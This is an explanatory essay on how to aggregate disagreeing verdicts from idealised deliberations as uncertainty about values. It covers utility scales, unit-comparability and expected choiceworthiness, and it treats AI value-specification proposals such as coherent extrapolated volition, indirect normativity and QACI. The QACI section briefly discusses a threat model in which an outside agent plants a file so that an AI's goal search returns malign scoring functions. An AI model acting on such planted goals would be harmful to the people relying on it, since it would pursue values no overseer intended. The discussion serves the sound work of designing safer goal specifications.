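# How to represent disagreement among repeated idealised deliberations as uncertainty about values

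## What a set of disagreeing deliberations contains

Some theories of value define what a person ought to care about as whatever she would care about after ideal reflection, with all the relevant information, plenty of time, a calm mind and no mistakes in her reasoning. An idealised deliberation is a process of this kind, real or hypothetical, whose conclusion someone treats as authoritative about values. Moral philosophers have used the idea since the mid-twentieth century, and some writers on AI safety later used it to specify what a very capable machine should aim at.

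The easy cases involve a mistake of fact. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for the goal of a superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. If Fred knew it was in box B, he would ask for box B, and hardly anyone would hesitate to say he wants box B. The case is harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and has to decide how to write the code of a benevolent AI. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs.

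The question of what Fred would conclude may have more than one answer. A run is a single idealised deliberation by a given deliberator, with a given starting point and framing, and a verdict is the conclusion it reaches. When several runs reach different verdicts, anyone who meant to defer to ideal reflection has to decide how the whole set of verdicts should guide their actions.

Suppose a foundation can spend a sum of money (A) entirely on people alive now, (B) partly on them and partly on future generations, or (C) entirely on future generations. Its trustees distrust their first reactions, so they run ten idealised deliberations on the question, and the ten runs disagree.

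### What can differ from run to run

More facts would not necessarily have prevented this disagreement. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government that is deciding whether to tax carbon emissions and knows everything relevant about the effects. The tax would make people alive now worse off, but it would benefit people in the future by more. The government's members can still be unsure what they ought to do, because they do not know how to weigh future people against present ones. The foundation's runs could likewise agree on every consequence of every grant and still disagree about this weighting.

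Deliberations can diverge by chance. Yudkowsky uses the word "spread" for unpredictability or randomness in a person's extrapolated wishes, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The chance may reflect real quantum randomness, a deterministic but unknown cause, or a computation too large for anyone to carry out. He distinguishes spread from "muddle", which is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Muddle can occur within a single run, whereas spread shows up only when one compares several.

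The order of the arguments may matter too, even if every run covers all of them. A deliberator who begins with the case for treating all generations alike may come to treat it as settled, and then judge every appeal to present suffering against it. If she had begun in a hospital ward, she might have settled on something else. Framing works in a similar way. A deliberation about the foundation's choice can open with "Should we abandon people who need help today?" or with "Should a person's date of birth decide whether she counts?", even though the money and the effects are the same.

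Deliberations can also disagree because different people carry them out. MacAskill and colleagues observe that equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree on many moral questions. They suggest that these people may have different moral evidence, meaning intuitions, life experiences and familiarity with arguments, or that one of them may be biased or have made a mistake. Idealisation is supposed to remove the bias and the mistakes, and a long enough deliberation could acquaint everyone with the same arguments. It is much less clear that deliberation could, or should, give two people the same intuitions.

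In Yudkowsky's account, more idealisation can increase disagreement as well as reduce it. If a person is torn about what kind of person to become, extrapolating her wish to be better can make hundreds or millions of her other decisions uncertain too. Extrapolation can also reduce uncertainty, when a nicer version of her would settle a question that she now finds open.

### What a run returns

A verdict can be a chosen option, a ranking of the options, or a utility function, which assigns a number to each option. Proposals for using idealised deliberation in AI have tended to use numerical verdicts. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a post from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, defines the utility of an action as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises his earlier, more elaborate proposal, which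 is to make a mathematical model of a single human brain, specify an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on the good, and take as the goal whatever utility function it produces. The definition works even if nobody runs the model, just as one can define the number of primes below some gigantic number without being able to count them.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, claimed only that his recipe defined the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. The recipe specifies one brain and one environment, so its output is unique by stipulation. The same recipe with a different brain or environment might define a different function.

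Suppose the foundation's ten runs return utility functions, and that these fall into three types.

| Verdict | Runs | A: people alive now | B: split | C: future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Type 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The trustees would lose information if the runs had returned less. If each run had returned only its chosen option, the trustees would see five votes for A and five for C, and would have no reason to consider B further. Rankings would show them that B comes second every time, but would make types 2 and 3 look identical, since both put C first and A last. Rankings would also leave the trustees with a tie, because any comparison of two options would split the runs five to five. The trustees need the numbers to see that B is nearly as good as the best option on type 1, a little better than halfway up on type 2, and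 close to the bottom on type 3.

Some runs may yield less information. Some moral theories only sort options into permissible and impermissible, and MacAskill and colleagues are inclined to treat these in the same way as theories that only rank options. A run might also end with no way to compare two options, which would leave its ranking incomplete.

### What the numbers mean

The standard account of what a utility of 8 measures comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains their method in steps. We first give two options any two numbers, with the higher number going to the better option. For type 1, we can set C at 0 and A at 10. To place B, we offer the deliberator a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with some probability and C otherwise, and adjust the probability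 until she is indifferent. If that happens at 80%, the lottery is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so B is also worth 8. On type 2, she is indifferent between B and a 60% chance of C with A otherwise. On type 3, a 10% chance of C is enough.

The method works only if the preferences are orderly, and von Neumann and Morgenstern listed the conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options or lotteries, the deliberator prefers one or is indifferent.
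- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her preferences, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between them is worse.
- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, it remains so when she mixes each of them, with the same probability, with the same third thing.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities matter, so a lottery over lotteries is no better or worse than a simple lottery with the same odds.

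They proved that if a deliberator's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that the deliberator ranks lotteries by their average utility. They also proved that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If U represents the preferences, then so does V = αU + β, for any positive number α and any number β (in the notation of Denti 2015, *Expected Utility*).

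A scale with this much freedom is an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it is a mistake to call the warmer day "twice as hot". Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit these steps are 36 and 18 degrees. Likewise, on type 1 the gap between A and B is a quarter of the gap between B and C for any choice of zero and unit, because β cancels in each gap and α cancels in the ratio.

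The 100 in the table may therefore mean nothing. Dividing the type 3 numbers by ten gives 0, 1 and 10, which represent the same preferences. *Pinpointing Utility*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, more strictly defines a utility function as a whole class of functions related by changes of zero and unit, so the one somebody writes down is just one member of the class. On that reading, a type 3 run shows that B is a poorer substitute for C than it is in a type 2 run, but not that more is at stake.

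The zero point of a utility function is also easy to get wrong. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* describes someone who gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, with no ice cream implicitly at 0. She prefers a 50% chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain, since 4 is more than 3. Adding 4 to every utility preserves her preference, because vanilla rises to 7 and the lottery to 8, the average of 12 for chocolate and 4 for no ice cream. Her preference seems to flip only if no ice cream is mistakenly left at 0, which gives the lottery a utility of 6.

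Attitudes to gambles and strengths of preference may be different things, and the method may not separate them. A type 1 deliberator might put B at 8 because she thinks it nearly as good as A, or because she dislikes gambling and B is the safe option. Economists argued about this for years, and *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice* works out the conditions under which a utility function derived from lotteries and a function that measures differences in preference define the same interval scale. The foundation's case assumes that the two coincide. They might not in real runs, so trustees who wanted to know how much better one option is than another would have to ask for that separately.

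### Why nobody can just add the verdicts up

If we add the functions and pick the option with the highest total, the winner depends on how each function is scaled. With one type 1 verdict and one type 2 verdict, the numbers in the table give totals of 10 for A, 14 for B and 10 for C, so B wins. But 0, 60 and 100 represent type 2 just as well as 0, 6 and 10 do, and with those numbers the totals are 10, 68 and 100, so C wins. With 0, 0.6 and 1, the totals are 10, 8.6 and 1, so A wins. In general, if we multiply the type 2 numbers by k before adding, A wins when k is below 1/3, B wins when k is between 1/3 and 2, and C wins when k is above 2. Neither verdict determines k, so the sum is undefined, not just hard to know, until someone chooses a common unit.

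(The zeros do no harm here. Adding a constant to a whole function raises every option's total by the same amount.)

According to Coulhon and Mongin (1989), the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's function is a weighted sum of the individual ones plus a constant. Applied to verdicts instead of individuals, the theorem supports combining them in a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine how much each verdict should count. The coefficients depend on the units chosen for each function, so doubling a function and halving its coefficient leaves the sum unchanged.

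The trustees lack what MacAskill and colleagues call unit-comparability. Two theories are unit-comparable if one can meaningfully claim that the difference between two options on one theory is some multiple of the difference between two options on the other. Philosophers have long disputed whether such claims are ever true of rival moral theories, and the same dispute applies to verdicts from idealised deliberations.

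### Three questions for any representation

Any representation the trustees build from their ten verdicts has to give each type of verdict a weight. Using each type's share of the runs as its weight (0.5 for type 1, 0.3 for type 2 and 0.2 for type 3) needs an argument, because a share only records how often a type came up, while a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If the trustees had started more runs from the hospital ward, type 1 might have had seven runs out of ten, and it is hard to see why that alone should have made anyone more confident in it.

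They also have to decide what scale to put each verdict on. Scale is separate from weight, but the two are easy to confuse because they are multiplied together in the sum. Two runs with the numbers 0, 10 and 100 contribute exactly as much to the total as twenty runs with 0, 1 and 10. A trustee who complains that type 3 has too much influence might be objecting to its credence or to its unit, and the remedy depends on which.

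The final question is how the result guides choice. Sometimes this is easy. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally and is unsure whether animal welfare matters morally. The risotto is better if it does and no worse if it doesn't, so she should order the risotto, and she needs neither precise credences nor a common unit to decide. The foundation's choice is harder because each of its options beats each of the others on at least one type of verdict. A representation might pick out one best option, or a compromise that no run put first, or it might only rule some options out and leave the trustees to choose among the rest.

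Four methods answer these questions. Expected choiceworthiness averages the strength of the reasons for an option across the verdicts, weighted by the credence in each, so it requires a common unit from the start. A moral parliament gives each verdict delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain or vote over what to do. Variance normalisation creates a common unit by rescaling the utility functions so that each has the same variance over a fixed set of options, and then adds them. A set of utility functions keeps all the functions without weights and ranks one option above another only where every function agrees.

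## From one ideal observer to many disagreeing runs, 1952 to 2023

The first philosophers to define value by ideal reflection mostly wrote as if the reflection would have one outcome, so they had little use for methods like these. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Roderick Firth (1952) proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly picture them all at once. The observer has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone involved. His reactions are consistent, and he is otherwise a normal human being. Firth had to exclude ethical facts from the observer's knowledge because it would be circular to define "right" by the approval of someone who already knew what was right.

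In Firth's definition, "any ideal observer" means every ideal observer, so an act is neither right nor wrong if one approves of it and another disapproves. Normal people differ in temperament even when they are calm, impartial and well informed, so this could happen often. If the foundation's ten runs were ten of Firth's observers, five would favour spending everything on people alive now and five would favour spending it all on future generations. Neither choice would then be right, and the trustees would still have to decide how to spend the money.

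Later writers developed what philosophers call full-information accounts, which replaced the impartial observer with an improved version of the person whose good is in question. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind at the right moments. The information is whatever the science and public evidence of her day support, and nobody tries to persuade her of anything. A fear of dogs that began with one bite in childhood would probably fade as she dwelt on how rarely dogs bite. But some desires may be so deeply rooted that no information would shift them, and Brandt accepted that these would count as rational. Because the therapy starts from a person's existing desires, two people could complete it perfectly and still want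 different things.

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turned the improved self into an adviser. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie is ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, an idealised version of him who has full and vivid knowledge of his condition and makes no errors of reasoning, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty.

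David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, idealised less. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Lewis left open how far the people covered by "we" would agree.

### One person, several fully informed selves

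These accounts left room for differences between people. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) attacked the seemingly safer assumption that a single person, once fully informed, would have a single view of what was good for her. Roughly, his argument begins with a person who wants to know which of the lives open to her would be best.

1. Some of the facts that matter to her choice are facts about what each life is like to live.
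2. A written report can't fully convey these facts to someone who has never had similar experiences.
3. So her ideal self has to live the lives, or go through something very much like living them.
4. She can't do this one life after another with her memory intact, because the earlier lives would change what the later ones are like. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society holds for her. Someone who remembers having lived those other options can't experience that life.
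5. She might instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then have to judge the lives together, after caring about quite different things in each of them, and there is no guarantee that a single stable ranking would come out.

Sobel also worried about how a being with vastly more knowledge and experience would regard her ordinary self. Such a being might think her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead than alive with severe brain damage.

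Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, traced the difficulty to the traits that make someone a particular person. A person's temperament and sensitivities partly determine which facts strike her and how. To appreciate a life from the inside, she would need the traits of someone living it, but different lives often require traits that exclude one another. Nobody can be both timid and reckless, or both pious and scornful of piety. If the ideal self keeps her own traits, she cannot fully appreciate some of the information, and if she takes on everyone's, it is unclear whether she has a point of view at all. Rosati then asked why such a being's preferences should have any authority over the original person.

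David Velleman (1988) had already raised a related problem in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'*. One can represent the same fact vividly in more than one way, and a person's desires may respond differently to each. A table of deaths and a photograph of a single patient can both be accurate, and "ideally vivid" doesn't specify which to show or in what order.

One of several replies is to ask for less information. A woman choosing between two jobs doesn't need to know what every possible life is like, and the foundation's trustees need to know only about the lives of their possible beneficiaries. This makes the problem much smaller, but somebody has to decide which information is relevant, and people with different values will decide differently.

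Another reply is that imperfect acquaintance may be good enough. People compare life in two countries they have lived in, or life before and after having children, and we don't usually dismiss their comparisons just because they can't occupy both standpoints at once. This seems right for similar lives, but it is less reassuring for very different ones, since a convert's new beliefs affect how she remembers her old life.

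A defender could also give up the single standpoint. Different ideal selves could each become acquainted with some of the lives, keep the traits they need to appreciate them, and report back. This answers most of Sobel and Rosati's objections to the coherence of full information, because no single self has to take in every life at once. But the theory then gives several verdicts, so "what she would want if fully informed" no longer refers to one thing.

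### Ideal reflection as a machine's goal

Writers on AI safety later used ideal reflection to specify what a machine should value. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* uses that term for attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* deals with future machines whose goals are a utility function over states of affairs, and an idealised deliberation is one way to specify that function. A philosopher can leave disagreements between ideal selves unresolved, but an engineer who wants the machine to act has to resolve them or decide how it should act in the meantime.

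Yudkowsky wanted the machine to act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He included the last condition because people influence one another, and he didn't want to extrapolate what each would become in isolation.

Besides spread and muddle, he introduces distance, which measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

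Yudkowsky's example is Fred again, who has decided to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, when in fact Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If we extrapolate that growth, the later Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition and calls this a medium-distance judgement. Distance and spread can vary independently. Every version of Fred who grew up might reject the murder, which would be distance without spread, while his wish for a banana tomorrow can have plenty of spread and hardly any distance.

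Yudkowsky has two rules for large spread. The first is that when humanity's future wishes depend on decisions people have not yet made, the machine should leave the options open and wait rather than act on the most probable outcome. The second is that spread and distance should weaken instructions much faster than prohibitions. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He requires less agreement for a prohibition because it takes less influence to keep the future out of one narrow region than to steer it into one.

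In his proposal, the majority need not prevail, since a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. This requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, but he gives no unit for measuring it. He also doesn't say how quickly "do this" should lose force as spread grows, and he calls all three quantities ad hoc.

One can still try the rules on the foundation. Suppose we read a run's lowest-ranked option as a warning. Half of the runs warn against C, half warn against A, and none warns against B. If warnings count for more than recommendations, B survives, even though no run recommended it. (A type 3 run gives B only 10 out of 100, so one could argue that it objects to B as well. The answer depends on where one draws the line between a poor option and a forbidden one.)

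If the trustees could leave the money in the bank, they would follow the first rule by doing so while the runs disagreed. But then people who need help this year wouldn't get it. A type 1 deliberator would count that as a serious loss, while a type 3 deliberator might hardly mind, so waiting is not neutral between the verdicts. Leaving options open is easiest to defend when every run agrees that waiting does little harm.

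Yudkowsky also says that when spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

Before he finished the essay, he changed his mind about the rules on coherence and influence. He came to see them as features of one possible good future, and no longer wanted to build them into the machine's first instructions by default. He reasoned that a requirement to compromise is very hard to remove if people must compromise on how to remove it.

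He also didn't assume that everything would converge. Different acceptable ways of defining a person's volition might all lead to the same final definition, or each might lead to its own stable one. The machine could search the possible endpoints for one that was clearly best. If several remained, each the best by its own standard, he was content with any of them so long as it was a good place to live. He offered, half in jest, to choose the program's random seeds by rolling thirteen dice, but he was serious about picking one run and following it.

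### One brain, for a very long time

In April 2012, Christiano published his formalization of "indirect normativity", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The formalization uses only one brain and one environment, so it does not produce multiple verdicts to combine.

The simulated person need not return a complete utility function. In the version he discussed with readers, the process would probably return just a number, which the AI would try to control. In a later version, the person returns a function that gives each action a number between 0 and 1. The plan was to let reflection continue long enough that one could expect it to have converged adequately. He did not prove that it would converge, so this expectation was a hope about human beings.

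The bounds stop any run from having unlimited influence, but they don't make the same mark mean the same thing in two runs. Suppose one run gives A, B and C marks of 1, 0.8 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. The averages are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, so B wins. Now suppose the second deliberator has the same preferences but gives lower marks, still within the bounds, of 0, 0.006 and 0.01. The averages are now 0.5, 0.403 and 0.005, so A wins.

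The more serious worry is whether different simulations would converge. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every design choice in the simulation is also an ethical choice. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out. But our own capacity to suffer is part of why we care about the suffering of others, so there is also a reason to include it. A third design would let the simulated person feel hunger but make no decisions while hungry. The designers also have to decide how long the simulation lasts, and small differences could have large effects over hundreds of subjective years.

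The same essay considers what convergence would require. It compares the possible utility functions to a landscape in which reflection climbs towards better ones. If there are many peaks, different runs may stop at different ones. If the best function can be recognised even from a lower peak, nearly every run would eventually reach it. The essay's author doubts that convergence is certain enough to stake the future on, and adds that a powerful optimiser pursuing a slightly wrong function may bring about a very different world from one pursuing the right function. Nobody has watched a person reflect for centuries, so both the hope of convergence and the doubt about it rest on intuition. Repeating the procedure with different settings would at least show whether the answer changed.

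### A counterfactual question with many answers

The question-answer counterfactual interval, a 2023 proposal, includes disagreement in its definition from the start. Leake and Persson, of the organisation Orthogonal, set out the mathematics. A person reads a question in an ordinary file, and some time later an answer appears in another file. The interval is the history between the question and the answer. The mathematics defines what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question of the same length.

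To define this, one has to say which file and which stretch of history, in purely mathematical terms. The method goes through these steps.

1. Consider all the computations that could be our universe, and give more weight to the simpler ones.
2. Search each of them for the question file, with two other large files as landmarks. Someone makes one landmark before the question and the other after it, but before the AI starts. They might contain a full description of the plan, the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia.
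3. Replace the question with another, such as "return a good scoring of actions", and follow the altered history until an answer appears. A special signature marks the file as an answer.
4. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that defines a score for every action the AI could take.
5. Combine the scoring functions that come back under the different hypotheses, and have the AI look for an action with a high combined score.

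The last step is needed because the hypotheses differ on where the file is and what answer would follow. Leake and Persson suggest that the combination could be a simple average. They also consider a bargaining rule, which might make it harder for some functions to threaten others.

They do include a normalisation, but it solves a different problem from the trustees'. For each possible location of the question, they make the weights of the possible answers add up to one, so that a hypothesis does not lose influence merely because its answer is hard to find. This determines how much weight each function gets, but it doesn't rescale the scores.

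In a forum exchange with Leake, a commenter restated the proposal in terms of utility functions over policies, where a policy is a complete plan for how the AI will behave. Let α be a hypothesis about the world and μ the probability distribution over hypotheses. Under hypothesis α, the person's answer defines a utility function u_α, which gives policy π the value u_α(π). The combined function is

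u(π) = ∫ u_α(π) dμ(α).

The integral is a weighted average. With only three hypotheses, of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would be 0.5 times the first function's value for π, plus 0.3 times the second's, plus 0.2 times the third's. The AI then chooses a policy that makes this total as large as possible. (In Leake and Persson's own version the functions score single actions, because their AI acts only once. They considered asking for a proper utility function and saw no clear benefit.)

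The weights here are probabilities that a hypothesis about the world is true, so the average treats the disagreement as ignorance, but disagreement between equally sound deliberations may not be ignorance. The formula also assumes that one unit of u_α represents the same amount of value under every hypothesis, which the person's preferences don't guarantee. If a hypothesis with 1% probability returns a function whose numbers are a thousand times larger than the others, it can contribute about ten times as much to the differences between policies as all the other hypotheses combined.

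The commenter suggested that the last step should instead be to draw one hypothesis at random from μ and choose the policy that is best according to its function alone. Suppose that hypotheses in which the answer is malign have 5% of the probability, perhaps because some other agent has planted a file for the search to find. (Leake and Persson try to prevent this by having the search prefer the matching histories that are closest in time.) If the AI averages, the malign functions influence every choice it makes, whereas drawing a single function gives a 95% chance that they have no influence. The commenter thought 5% a conservative figure and suspected that sampling would be safer, but wasn't sure.

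Sampling needs no common unit. Doubling all the numbers in a function doesn't change which policy is best by that function, so one can follow a verdict without asking how its scale compares with anyone else's. The cost is that the chosen policy ignores all the other verdicts. If the trustees drew one of their ten runs, they would spend everything on people alive now with probability 0.5 and everything on future generations with probability 0.5. They would never choose B, although every run ranks it second. (Writers on moral parliaments have debated whether lotteries of this kind are a good way to settle moral disagreement.)

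The commenter preferred to sample one hypothesis at the start and keep it throughout. If the AI instead sampled again at each step, its chance of avoiding every malign hypothesis over n steps would be 0.95 to the power n. By the fourteenth step, it would more likely than not have acted on at least one malign hypothesis, and one such step might be enough to do lasting damage.

However, sampling can't be an improvement for anyone who trusts the averaged function, u. The AI that averages chooses the policy with the highest u, and the value of a lottery over policies is the average of their values, which can't be higher than the best. Someone who prefers sampling must reject something in the average. They might doubt the common unit, or think that malign functions should get no weight at all, not even in proportion to their probability.

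Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gives a case in which combining looks clearly better. Suppose the value of the world is proportional to the number of duck-like things in it, but we are unsure whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If we pick a meaning at random, we have a 50% chance of a world full of the most valuable pattern and a 50% chance of a world with no value. If we give the machine a utility function that rewards both, it may find a structure that does reasonably well on both. A structure 90% as good as the best on each meaning would be worth 0.9 for certain, against an average of 0.5 for the random pick. Bostrom would rather have a machine that found out what "duck-like" really means, but he suggests that if we had several plausible ways of defining that inquiry, we could try to combine those too.

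His condition is that we not mix in components that might contain outright evil or anti-human values, though components that are at worst neutral would only dilute the result. A mixture protects well against leaving out something valuable, but poorly against including something terrible. The commenter's malign 5% breaks this condition, so the two examples can support opposite conclusions without either being mistaken.

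Bostrom also offers a formula for mixing a main utility function U₁ with a second function U₂ that always lies between 0 and 1. If U₁ is positive and we ignore a very small extra term, the formula is U = U₁(1 + γU₂), where γ sets how much U₂ matters. With γ at 0.1, U₂ can raise the total by at most a tenth. Doubling U₁ doubles U and changes no choices, so U₁'s unit doesn't matter. But adding a constant to U₁ does change choices, because it increases the amount that U₂ multiplies. The formula therefore depends on where U₁'s zero is set, and a von Neumann–Morgenstern function has no natural zero, just as it has no natural unit.

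The duck example avoids these difficulties because both meanings give us something to count, and it is natural to suppose that one duck-like thing is worth the same whichever meaning is right. The trustees have nothing similar to count. A type 1 run and a type 3 run disagree about what a grant to people alive now is worth, and neither run includes a rate for converting its units of value into the other's.

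## Expected choiceworthiness and the problem of comparing theories, from 1989

The simplest way to combine the foundation's verdicts is to average them, but without an exchange rate between the verdicts it is hard to know what the average means. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, we multiply the strength of the reasons for it on each verdict (its choiceworthiness) by our credence in that verdict and add up the results:

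EC(a) = Σ p_i · CW_i(a)

Here a is the option, p_i is the credence in verdict i, and CW_i(a) is the choiceworthiness of a on that verdict. The rule is to choose an option with the highest total. If the trustees use each type's share of the runs as its credence, and take the numbers exactly as the runs returned them, they get:

- A: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 5
- B: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.8
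- C: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 23

C wins by a wide margin, but 20 of its 23 points come from the two type 3 runs. If those runs had returned 0, 1 and 10, which represent the same preferences, the totals would have been 5, 6 and 5, and B would have won. If the scales for types 1 and 2 stay fixed and type 3 gives B a tenth of C's score, C wins only if its type 3 score is above about 15.6. So the trustees would spend everything on future generations because two runs happened to use large numbers.

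### Why average at all?

Ted Lockhart (2000), Jacob Ross (2006), Andrew Sepielli (2009) and, later, MacAskill and Ord have defended versions of this rule for choices between moral theories. Their main argument is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard advice is to maximise expected utility. Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that we don't have separate decision theories for the weather, elections and financial markets. Anyone who wants a separate one for morality therefore needs to justify it.

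One possible reason is that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that utilitarianism is true. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. The digit is a matter of necessity too, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to ten cents for the bet. (Standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so it needs some repair to allow this, whatever we think about moral uncertainty.)

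They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal if it is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If moral and factual doubts called for different decision rules, it might be very important for her to find out which kind she had before she ordered dinner, which seems absurd.

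The rule also takes account of how much is at stake. In another of their cases, Susan gives equal credence to the view that the welfare of chimpanzees has no moral value and the view that it has a lot. Two options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Her third option is slightly wrong on both, so she is certain that it is wrong, but it is still plausibly the one she should choose. The foundation's split grant is a similar hedge.

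The analogy doesn't show that people should be neutral about risk. MacAskill and colleagues are open to giving extra weight to bad outcomes when people are uncertain about the facts, and in that case they would do the same for moral uncertainty. They apply the argument only to theories whose differences in choiceworthiness are comparable.

### The missing exchange rate

Many philosophers have doubted that we can compare the stakes under different moral theories. James Hudson (1989) and Edward Gracely (1996) denied that we can, and John Broome (2012) thinks we almost never can. MacAskill and colleagues report that Broome called the problem "devastating" in conversation, and that Derek Parfit called it "fatal".

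According to a theory of rights, it would be wrong to kill one person to save fifty, and according to utilitarianism, it would be wrong not to. It isn't obvious how anyone could find out which wrong would be greater. Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, compares averaging such quantities to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. Brian Hedden (2016), whose example MacAskill and colleagues discuss, imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and cut average happiness from h to h/2.

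1. The total rises from 6 billion × h to 24 billion × h/2, or 12 billion × h. On the total view, the policy gains 6 billion × h.
2. The average falls from h to h/2. On the average view, the policy loses h/2.
3. If one unit of total happiness counts for as much as one unit of average happiness, the gain is 12 billion times the loss.
4. So expected choiceworthiness favours the policy unless we are more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view.

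Hedden thinks this is crazy and doesn't think another unit would help. Suppose we choose a unit that makes the gain and loss equal in this case. If the population rose to 240 billion instead, again at half the happiness, the gain on the total view would be 19 times the loss on the average view. If it rose only to 12.6 billion, the gain would be a twentieth of the loss. With any fixed unit, the total view dominates when the increase is large and the average view dominates when it is small.

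MacAskill and colleagues don't accept that such dominance refutes a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected utility, but nobody would have inferred that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seemed.

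I think they are right, but their point only defends comparisons that we already have some reason to make. A more general objection is that there can be no such comparisons. If a theory is just a ranking of options and lotteries, its unit is as arbitrary as a verdict's, so nothing in two theories can fix the ratio between their units. Makins distinguishes this problem from the worry that rival theories measure different things, such as welfare and the fulfilment of duties. Arbitrary units are a problem even when two theories measure the same thing, as with two versions of prioritarianism (the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is) that differ only in how much more the benefit matters.

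### Where a common unit might come from

Ross and Sepielli each suggested looking for judgements that two theories share. If the difference in value between some pair of options is the same on both theories, that difference can serve as the unit. To identify such a pair, Sepielli looked for three options whose gaps stand in the same ratio on both theories. This fails because different shared judgements can give different exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which Annie and Betty have each lived for sixteen years and will live nine more if we save them. For a utilitarian who counts years, each rescue is worth 9. For a prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's years, it is worth √25 − √16, or 1. Both agree that saving the second woman adds as much value as saving the first, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. But if Annie and Betty are sixty-four,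 each rescue is still worth 9 to the utilitarian and only √73 − √64, about 0.54, to the prioritarian. Both still agree that the two rescues add equal value, but one prioritarian unit now equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones. Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

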